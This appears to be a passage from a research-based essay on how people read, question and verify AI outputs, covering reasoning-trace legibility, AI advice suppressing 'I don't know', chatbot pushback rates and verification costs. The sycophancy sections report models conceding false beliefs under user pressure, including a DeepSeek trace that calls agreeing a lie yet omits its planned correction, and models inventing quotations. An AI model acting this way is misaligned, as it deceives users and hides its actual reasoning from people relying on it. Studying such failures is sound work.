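| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The plan was the most popular format, but participants located little more than half of the errors with it. With plain steps, they located nearly all of the errors and raised the fewest false alarms. After the test, participants most often chose the subproblem format as the best for locating errors and for critical evaluation. They located 90.5% of the errors with it, but they also reported errors in a fifth of the sound traces, more than with any other format.

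Lim and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between preference and performance. That description fits the plan, though only 13 people voted for the plan and 11 for plain steps. Preference was a poor guide to performance, but the two weren't opposites.

The percentages are also imprecise because each person judged each format once in this part of the study, which gives at most 50 judgements per format, with sound and flawed traces combined. Participants saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could compare a flawed version with a sound one, which the physician can't do. The traces also averaged fewer than four steps. In a trace that short, a heading that announces a plan mostly adds reading. It might be useful in a trace of four hundred steps, but the experiment didn't test traces that long.

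### Readable for whom?

A reasoning trace doesn't have to make sense to people to be useful for training a model. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small language models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. They compared four kinds of training text: raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of those traces, post-hoc explanations, and traces built by a simple program that picked out the relevant facts. Three of the four models did best after training on the raw traces.

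The researchers then showed each kind of text to 25 people, who rated it on a five-point scale. The raw traces scored lowest on whether readers could follow each step without confusion, at 3.46, against 4.28 for the explanations, 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's traces. Readers also found the raw traces by far the most mentally demanding (4.65, against 2.87 for the summaries). The program's traces, which people found clearest, were among the least useful for training.

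These were ratings of clarity, and no one had to catch a mistake. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, from the same research group, people who read summaries were slightly worse at judging answers than people who read the raw traces. The difference is well within chance, but the result gives no reason to think that the easier text improves judgement.

In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) kept the raw trace and tried to make it easier to navigate. Their system uses a language model to divide the trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. It shows the phases as blocks or along a timeline, with short summaries that open to reveal the original text. Eighteen people each examined three traces, one as plain text and one in each visual form, and one participant compared the plain text to "a book without chapters".

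People wrote better accounts of the model's strategy with the visualisations (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, against 1 with plain text). They also reported a lower workload, and the difference was significant with the blocks. Their estimates of how much of the trace was checking were far more accurate, but the screen displayed that share, so this is weak evidence of understanding.

They were no better at judging whether the answer was right. Seventeen of 18 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. At least one of the problems was easy, asking how many hair clips a girl had sold in two months, so there was hardly any room to improve. The experiment does not show whether understanding the strategy behind a hard answer helps a reader spot that it is wrong. A reader of the visualisation also depends on a second model, which chose the phases and wrote the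 summaries.

Experiments with people are slow, so Roytburg and colleagues tried to measure legibility with no people at all. They gave a much weaker model the first part of a stronger model's trace and asked it to finish the problem. If the trace sets out its steps fully, the weaker model should be able to carry on from it. Their main measure, transfer utility, is the weaker model's accuracy averaged over all the points at which they cut the trace:

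transfer utility = average of μ(x) over all cut points x

μ(x) is the share of problems the weaker model solves after seeing the first x% of the trace. If it solved 20% of the problems after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after the whole, the average of the four shares would be 50%.

They applied this to about 84,000 traces from 12 open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came 11th on transfer utility. Across the models, accuracy and transfer utility had a modest negative correlation (−0.39). But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, came first on transfer utility, so a strong model can still produce reasoning that weaker readers can follow.

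In mathematics, the measure also predicted how well weak models could judge whether a trace was correct. In graduate-level science it didn't, once the researchers controlled for trace length. They suggest that checking a science answer takes facts that the weak model lacks and the trace doesn't supply. People would face the same limit, since a lay reader could follow every step of an argument about skin lesions without knowing that one of its premises is false.

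Roytburg and colleagues say that legibility for people may differ from legibility for models, and it probably does. Longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility, but a physician would tire of reading 5,000 words of repetition and second thoughts that a small model can process easily.

### When the trace is too long to read

Felder and colleagues cite a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on mathematics questions. The traces of AI agents, which also take actions, can be longer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users, and eight said they read traces sometimes or often, though the researchers had picked people who knew reasoning models well. Hardly anyone will read 15,000 tokens carefully for each answer, so most people who say they follow such a trace have followed only part of it.

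She might look for the key steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which steps those are. They stopped a model at each step, let it continue 50 times from there, and counted how often it arrived at the same final answer. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in that probability once the step is in place:

advantage of a step = P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, before the step)

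In one geometry problem, the model's trace contained two sentences that raised the possibility of an error and looked equally important. The probability didn't move after the first. After the second, which uncovered a wrong sign in the position of one point, it rose from about 52% to about 94%.

Such steps are rare, and only about 1.8% of steps in the main test set changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick them out from the text, and the best fell far short of what the data allowed. Models trained for the task did better when the answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% when the answer was right. The traces came from small models doing mathematics, and the judges were also models. But Lim's participants, who had only a handful of steps to choose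 from, also agreed little on which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Advantage also measures how much a step affects the model's probabilities, which can differ from how much the argument depends on that step. A strong model may be certain to get a subsidiary calculation right, so writing it down changes no probabilities, even though the conclusion depends on it. A reader who wants to know whether the argument holds still has to check that step.

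That is a reason for readers to start from the conclusion and work back only through the steps it relies on. They can catch some failures this way without access to the model. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace that puts a triangle's hypotenuse at 16 but later uses 13 when adding up the sides. Tracing the 13 back to its origin exposes the change, which someone reading straight through may miss.

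Finding the dependencies between steps is hard. When Lim and colleagues asked which step introduced an important supporting fact or check, agreement was close to chance (0.07 for plain steps and 0.05 for subproblems). Several research tools now draw the links between steps for the reader. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) surveys these tools and cites an earlier warning that highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect ones persuasive.

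The reader can also set the reasoning trace aside and check each claim in the answer against the evidence for it. This works even if the trace is unfaithful, because the reader can check a source whether or not the model used it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that sets the claims in an answer about academic papers beside the evidence for them. In a test, 26 people trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how far they relied on its answers did not change significantly. Several participants, short of time, did little editing of the model's output.

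To follow the evidence, the physician would set aside most of the trace and identify the observations that the diagnosis of a harmless growth depends on. There may be only two or three, and she can check for them on the patient's back. If the recent change of colour isn't among them, reading more of the trace won't tell her how it would have affected the diagnosis, so she has to ask the system.

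## Questioning an answer and withholding judgement

To question an AI system's answer, the physician first has to notice that she doesn't know whether the patch is harmless. She can then ask the system for its reasons and for what information it left out or never had, such as the recent change of colour. Finally, she decides whether she knows enough to name a diagnosis. If she doesn't, she can suspend judgement by declining to name one.

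A ready answer can stop this sequence at the first step. Someone who already has a plausible diagnosis in front of her may never notice that she was unsure.

### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. One was about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants had advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model nearly always got them wrong. It described the uniform, which is white and red, as blue, bright yellow, or white with dark blue trim.

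In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model each question. In the later studies, they saw one of three recorded answers from the model. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside every question. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as suspended judgement, and counted a tentative guess as an answer.

| Study | People | Advice | Money at stake | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
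|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | On request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | Automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Automatic | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

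Almost nobody with AI advice said "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for the advice. They also got fewer questions right, so some must have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. In Study 4, when no money was at stake, the share of wrong answers rose from 38% to 92%. People in Study 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

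When money was at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. People could therefore expect to gain money by answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 4, 45% of the answers that people without AI gave were correct, just below that threshold. Based on the published rates, they would have lost about 4 cents each over the six questions, while people with AI would have lost about 39 cents each.

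The stakes did help a little. People asked for advice less often (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3), and the share of correct answers among those with AI was five to seven percentage points higher. In Studies 3 and 4, about 6% more of their responses were "I don't know". The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on suspending judgement, but none of the three studies confirmed this.

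### Why it matters that the AI was wrong

People with access to this AI said "I don't know" less often and were less accurate. The fall in suspended judgement therefore doesn't mean that more people knew the answer, as it could have if the AI had usually been right. Because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, the studies establish that access to the AI caused both changes.

These results don't establish that AI advice usually makes people less accurate. When the researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. With advice from models like these, people who stopped saying "I don't know" might well have scored higher. Nobody has yet tested whether suspended judgement declines as much when the advice is usually right.

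The results also don't show that participants were irrational. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but the published procedure doesn't mention telling participants this. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films had some reason to accept its answer, so the experiment may not meet Hullman and colleagues' standard for calling a decision biased.

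The paper suggests that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. But the confidence ratings fit a simpler account, in which the threshold stays the same and the AI's advice raises people's confidence above it. Someone who answers only when more than 50% confident would decline at 30% and answer at 76%. Telling people to be more cautious would address a low threshold, while misplaced confidence calls for better evidence about when the AI fails.

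The studies had no group with advice from a search engine or another person, so the effect may not be specific to AI. The effect contrasts with the stubbornness that Berger and colleagues found, perhaps because many people in their datasets had already answered once and the film participants had not. The tasks also differed, but answering first may matter, since the physician who forms her own suspicion first has something to weigh the suggestion against. In their experiments on cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave found a similar mix of lower accuracy and higher confidence, but they didn't measure whether people declined to answer.

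### How often people question a chatbot

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measured how often people question AI answers in ordinary use. The company analysed 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each with its Claude chatbot, all from one week in January 2026. A language model recorded which of 11 behaviours appeared in each conversation. Users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, and identified context it might be missing in 20.3%.

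These rates were lower in the 12.3% of conversations that produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

| Behaviour | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questions the reasoning | 13% | 16.2% |
| Identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21% |
| Specifies the format | 42.8% | 28.3% |

The 3.1 in the title of ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026) is the number of percentage points by which the rate of questioning fell. The rate itself was 13%.

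People who were producing something gave more instructions and asked fewer questions about the result. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished, that these tasks may depend less on facts, or that people may test the product outside the chat, for example by running a program. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Users questioned the AI's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations where they refined the output over several exchanges, and in 3.2% of the others. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation, but acknowledges that the link is only a correlation. Part of it may arise because longer conversations give more opportunities for any behaviour to appear, and because questioning an answer is itself a way of refining it.

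A rate per conversation also includes conversations with nothing worth checking. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked only at people's replies to checkable claims or recommendations. They used a language model to classify 368,644 such replies from two public collections of conversations. They distinguished checking, such as "What is your source?", from challenging, such as "The notice says Monday". People checked or challenged the AI in 28.7% of replies. In the rest, they continued without visible doubt, though some may have looked the answer up elsewhere.

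In the same study, a detector flagged 31.9% of the AI answers as appealing to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% of all the answers included a web address. Correcting for the detector's false positives lowers the first figure to about 21%. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, and the saved records may omit links that users saw on screen. Even so, phrases such as "according to the official notice" often came with nothing the user could open, which is a reason to ask for sources.

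Whether people question an answer also seems to depend more on whether it disagrees with them than on whether it is wrong. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations in which the user had stated a position and the model had clearly challenged or endorsed it. Users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. They pushed back after 19.3% of the challenges that a second AI system judged correct, but only 12.2% of the endorsements it judged incorrect.

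That comparison was exploratory, and two AI judges agreed only moderately on which positions were correct. If the result holds, the physician is more likely to question the system when it contradicts her suspicion of melanoma than when it confirms that suspicion. A wrong confirmation would then be the more dangerous error, because she would be less likely to question it.

In a survey in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verify factual content. This could be higher than Anthropic's 8.7% because people check outside the chat, because the groups of users differ, or because people overstate how often they check.

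### Asking the model "Are you sure?"

The physician can most easily question an answer by asking the system that gave it, but the reply may be affected by sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model can drop a correct answer because the user seems doubtful.

But the same doubt can prompt a model to correct a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both effects in four small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Qwen3-4B, had answered 66% of 1,000 questions correctly. Limited to 96 tokens before its final answer, it abandoned 8.4% of its correct answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers but corrected 43.2% of its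 wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

Lee gives a rule for when the challenge helps. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of correct answers it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The change is positive when a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that limit is 76%, and the model's accuracy was below it, so the challenge helped. A model with the same c and k but 90% accuracy would lose about eight points, because it would have many more correct answers that could change to wrong ones. Stronger models may well have better values of c and k, but Lee did not test any.

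The physician sees only whether the system keeps its answer. With the long replies, an answer that Qwen3-4B kept was correct about 75% of the time, compared with 66% before the challenge. A "yes, I'm sure" was therefore weak evidence that the answer was correct. The model also failed to correct 57% of its wrong answers.

The results for short factual answers are worse. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges with no content made models drop correct answers, but neither challenging nor asking again corrected wrong ones. These results may differ from Lee's because a model can sometimes reason its way to the right option in a multiple-choice question, whereas more reasoning won't supply a fact it lacks.

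### Apologies and reasons

A model can sound as if it has accepted a correction without changing its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) put scripted challenges to 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies and validated the user with an apology, praise or agreement in 85%. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. Someone who reads "You're right, I apologise" as a correction may not notice that the model has kept its claim.

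The models varied widely. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in about 40%. About 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were correct, so a model that abandoned its answer to one of these usually abandoned a correct one. Only 12% of all replies named a specific source. The models had no search tools, and a chatbot that can search the web may do better.

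Even recent commercial models become more likely to assert a false belief when a user keeps arguing for it. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was sure of something false and kept arguing for up to 25 turns. The user assumed a false fact in one set of 100 questions, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and a stereotype in another. The table gives the share of conversations in which the tested model had asserted the false belief.

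| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact columns include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model did not give the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the replies, including its own. Real users rarely argue for so long, and in Biswas and Lin's data only about a third of challenges were immediately followed by another. The results are already poor by turn 5, after at most four challenges, which is closer to ordinary use.

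Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning trace, the trace still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the concessions they analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek called agreeing with the user a lie in its trace and planned to add a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. To someone who read only the reply, the user's argument would have seemed to have persuaded the model.

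The reasons a model gives after being challenged therefore need the same caution as other post-hoc explanations. If the physician asks why the patch is harmless, the system will produce an argument that it is, and if she insists it is melanoma, the system may produce an argument for that instead. Palod and colleagues found that people who saw an argument for only one side caught the fewest wrong answers.

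She also cannot easily settle the matter by pasting in another chatbot's argument, because a well-argued mistake from one system can mislead another. The 2026 study *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* tested three kinds of misleading suggestion on probability exercises. A wrong justification written by a model cut performance by 34% in relative terms, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two kinds.

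### Questions with checkable answers

Some follow-up questions still give the physician useful information. In this invented exchange, she has described the patch in words and the system has suggested a seborrhoeic keratosis.

| Her question | The system's reply | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Are you sure? | Yes, the description is highly consistent with a seborrhoeic keratosis. | Nothing |
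| Can you double-check? | I have reviewed the case and my assessment is unchanged. | Nothing, and the reply doesn't show that any review took place |
| Which features in my description does this rest on? | The waxy surface and the sharp border. | Whether the patch has them |
| What findings would count against it? | Several colours, an irregular edge or a recent change. | The patch and the patient's history, where she finds the change of colour |
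| What information did you not have? | A photograph, the patient's age and any history of change. | Whether the answer changes once she supplies them |
| Which passage in the first article supports this? | A quotation with its section heading. | Whether the article contains it and whether it applies to this patient |

The first two questions ask the system to vouch for itself, while the others ask for a feature, a finding or a passage that exists outside the conversation. The system may still invent the quotation, but she can check the article for it.

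How she words the question matters too. *Not One Belief* reports that when a user suggests a short factual answer, the suggested answer itself accounts for almost all of the persuasive effect on the model. If she writes "Isn't this melanoma?" and the model agrees, she learns little. She would learn more by asking for the findings for and against each likely diagnosis, preferably in a new conversation that doesn't contain her suspicion.

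### When to withhold an answer

After all this, the physician may still be unsure, and whether she should commit to an answer depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose withholding counts as zero, a correct answer gains G and a wrong one loses L. Committing is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above:

L / (G + L)

In the film experiments G and L were both 10 cents, so the threshold was 50%. When the physician calls the patch harmless, she avoids a needless biopsy if she is right and misses a melanoma if she is wrong. If she considers a missed melanoma 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%.

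A persuasive reply might raise her confidence that the patch is harmless from 70% to 90%. That is still below the threshold, so she should say that she doesn't know yet and take the biopsy.

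## Verifying what an AI system produces

The physician can settle the question with the biopsy, whatever the AI system's reasoning was. Verification is most attractive when checking an answer takes far less work than producing one. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 may require trying one prime number after another, but checking the answer 83 and 97 only requires multiplying them.

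Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics, calls a check bounded if it confirms an answer with little effort and without redoing the work. For example, a student who could never have solved a differential equation can still substitute a proposed solution and see whether the two sides agree. Many answers have no check like this. If the student has to decide whether that equation was the right model of a growing population, there is nothing to substitute into, and the check is unbounded.

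### What each check can establish

| Check | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | A proof written in a formal language such as Lean | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Test suite | A program run on inputs with known outputs | The program works on those inputs | Whether it works on others |
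| Source to open | A quotation from an article | The article exists and contains the words | Whether the article is right and applies to the case |
| Independent calculation or measurement | A drug dose worked out again, or a biopsy | The figure or finding is right, within the method's own error | Whether it was the right thing to calculate or measure |
| Expert judgement only | The choice between two treatments | An expert sees nothing wrong | Anything the expert would also miss |

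One output often needs several of these checks. A treatment plan contains doses the physician can recalculate and claims she can look up, but it can pass both checks and still be the wrong plan for the patient.

ARC, a collection of puzzles, shows the limits of a test suite. The solver sees a few pairs of grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. A language model can simply output the answer grid. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) examines how much more computing is needed, for longer reasoning or repeated attempts, when the model must produce a program that anyone can run and that reproduces all the worked examples. Such a program may still be wrong, because many different rules can agree on three examples and disagree on the fourth. A formal proof can cover every input, and language models increasingly write such proofs for code, but the paper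 cites work that used hundreds of millions of tokens to do so.

Opening a source takes comparatively little effort, provided the source exists. In a test of five chatbots on health questions, none gave a fully accurate reference list, and the references scored 40% on average for completeness (BMJ, 2026). The researchers deliberately wrote difficult questions, so ordinary ones may produce better lists.

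### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check an output depends on four quantities: the probability p that it contains an error, the loss L if the error gets through, the chance d that the check catches it, and the cost C of checking. A check is worthwhile when:

p × L × d > C

Suppose the physician gets drug doses from an AI system. Looking up a dose takes two minutes, or $6 of her time. A wrong dose that reaches a patient does $2,000 of harm on average, because most wrong doses do little damage and a few do a great deal. If 5% of the doses are wrong and she catches 80% of those, each check saves 0.05 × $2,000 × 0.8 = $80, and she should obviously make it. (If checks also raise false alarms, their cost belongs in C.)

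Now suppose the system improves. The detection rates in this table are invented, but they fall with the error rate for reasons explained after the table.

| Doses that are wrong | Wrong doses she catches | Value of one check | Checks per error caught | Errors reaching patients per 10,000 doses, if she checks | If she doesn't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | $80 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
| 1% | 70% | $14 | 143 | 30 | 100 |
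| 0.5% | 50% | $5 | 400 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 30% | $0.60 | 3,333 | 7 | 10 |

At an error rate of 0.5%, a check costs $6 and saves $5, so under the model she should stop checking. If she still caught 80% of the errors, the check would save $8 and she should continue. She finds nothing in 399 checks out of 400, so she would understandably come to see checking as a waste of time even before it cost more than it saved.

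Once the physician stops checking, 50 wrong doses in 10,000 reach patients, compared with 30 when the system made twice as many errors and she was checking. In the model this is still an improvement, because the combined cost of harm and checking falls from $120,000 to $100,000. But the physician saves $60,000 of her time while the patients suffer $40,000 more harm. The person who does the checking often doesn't bear the loss from a missed error, so if she weighs only her own costs, she will stop checking too early.

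There are two reasons to expect people to catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve. First, people miss a larger share of things that are rare, as the students sorting blood cells did when few of the cells were cancerous. This doesn't apply to a test suite, which runs the same way however rare the errors are. Second, the remaining errors may be harder to see. An early prediction reported in Fortune (2023) was that better-tuned models would still fail, probably in obscure cases where a reader is less likely to notice.

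An average error rate is also a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) describes a February 2026 audit of six commercial chatbots, which used 2,100 questions about the day's news. Many were over 90% accurate on multiple-choice questions, but accuracy was worse in Hindi and fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a separate study of four chatbots, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

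This unevenness is useful to someone who knows where the errors are. An average error rate of 1% could mean 0.1% on nine tenths of the questions and 9.1% on the rest, in which case checking only that last tenth would cover 91% of the errors. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students to vary their effort in this way. It tells them to check every reference from a general-purpose chatbot, because invented references are common, and treats checking everything equally as a poor use of their time. But users rarely have error rates for their own kind of question.

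### Twenty-six quotations

Steven Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language while writing *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth. When the book was published in May 2026, it contained quotations that AI had made up or altered. Five days later, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one quotation. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 faulty quotations, including one attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she never said.

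The manuscript had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. By Rosenbaum's account, dead links, false document identifiers and quotations with no source were easy to spot, but some of the errors that "read cleanly" survived. He is defending his own book, but the account makes sense. An editor reading a fluent quotation can judge whether it sounds like the speaker, and language models are good at producing sentences that do. For that kind of reading, d is close to zero, so five rounds are hardly better than one.

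Opening the sources would have been a different check. The book has more than 400 citations. At ten minutes each, 400 would take about 67 hours, which is a lot of tedious work but not much in a project that lasted four years. It would also have spared readers the same work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that, in scientific papers, an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

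Some people check that cited sources exist. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about an invented citation to her work. Lawyers have faced court sanctions for skipping this check.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. That figure includes people who check some output but not all of it. Rosenbaum could truthfully have said he checked sometimes, but nobody looked up the quotations that turned out to be wrong in his book.

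### Explanations that make an answer checkable

An AI system can make its answers easier to check by giving the right kind of explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper uses a maze as its main example. If an AI system says only that a route to the exit exists, the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

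They compare the drawn route to what computer scientists call a certificate. Deciding whether a network can be coloured with three colours, so that no two linked points share a colour, may take a very long search, but checking a proposed colouring, which is the certificate, only requires looking at each link once. The certificate doesn't have to show how anyone found the colouring, so faithfulness hardly matters here.

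The explanations that researchers have tested typically highlight the features that most influenced the model, and most do not let a reader verify its answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A system labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlight may accurately show why the system got it wrong, but a reader has to read the rest of the review to discover the mistake. Highlighting works well for the question of where Albert Einstein was born, because a sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm contains the answer.

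Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies and asked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Together better than either alone | Not better | Better, but no clear benefit from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 21 | 3 |

The split is almost too clean. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they were classifying published studies whose results they could see. Five successes are also few. The argument doesn't depend entirely on the table, though, because they also show by simple arithmetic why a checkable answer is valuable even when it comes from a bad system. Imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she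 accepts those answers and does the rest herself:

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.80) = 82%

Certificates often work in only one direction. If a route crosses a wall, that route fails, but there may be another that works. Their usefulness also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, drawing the route to one of them doesn't help much. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to all three would help, but the person would still have to trust that each route was the shortest to its exit.

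Verification is harder in the physician's case than in any of the mazes. She can confirm that the lesion has the waxy surface and sharp border the system cited, but a melanoma may have them too.

### Effort, pay and mazes

If people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the reward, changing either should change how often they accept wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI.

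In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. As the mazes got harder, explanations reduced over-reliance, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Two further studies varied how easy the explanations were to use, and the easier ones reduced over-reliance more. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

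This accounts for many of the earlier disappointments. In one experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, participants judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed the ingredients. Checking the list took about as much effort as judging the meal. A person can then reasonably do the task alone or accept the answer, and the explanation changes little. On this view, over-reliance is a choice people make about effort, so designers can influence it. However, a maze is close to the ideal case for easy checking, because anyone can see whether a path hits a wall.

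Sources bring some of the same benefit to text. *PaperTrail* summarises a later experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong, while sources they could verify made them rely less on the wrong ones. But a source can seem to support a wrong answer, as some did for the physicians who used CORA.

*PaperTrail*'s interface sets each claim beside its evidence, marks claims that have no support, and shows what the answer omitted. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA tested it by editing two AI-written texts of about 300 words, one with this interface and one with ordinary source links. The texts were about four papers on Mars exploration.

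| Measure | Source links | Claim-by-claim evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the falls in trust and usability were statistically significant. People who trusted the model more also edited less when they used ordinary links (a correlation of 0.57), but there was almost no correlation when they used the new interface (0.06).

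The cost model makes the result less surprising. The evidence display made problems easier to find, but the participants still had to fix them. They had about 20 minutes per task and a slow system, and more than half mentioned the time pressure. They were unpaid volunteers and faced no consequences for leaving a mistake in. One said of the AI's output, "I figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand."

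The reliance measure also counts changed words, whether or not the changes improve accuracy. A participant who checked a sentence carefully, found it correct and left it alone would score the same as one who never read it. The study therefore shows that lower trust did not lead to more editing, but it cannot show whether people corrected more errors. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, some because they rushed through without using the interface. Those who rushed may be the most like people on a busy workday.

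### The skill needed to check

Fok and Weld note that even checking a maze solution requires knowing what counts as a valid path. Checking harder work requires more knowledge. Osano argues that judging whether a model suits a problem, or whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible, takes roughly as much competence as doing the work, and sometimes more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. He cites research by Selden and Selden (2003) in which undergraduates judged purported proofs poorly and sometimes relied on format and symbols instead of logic.

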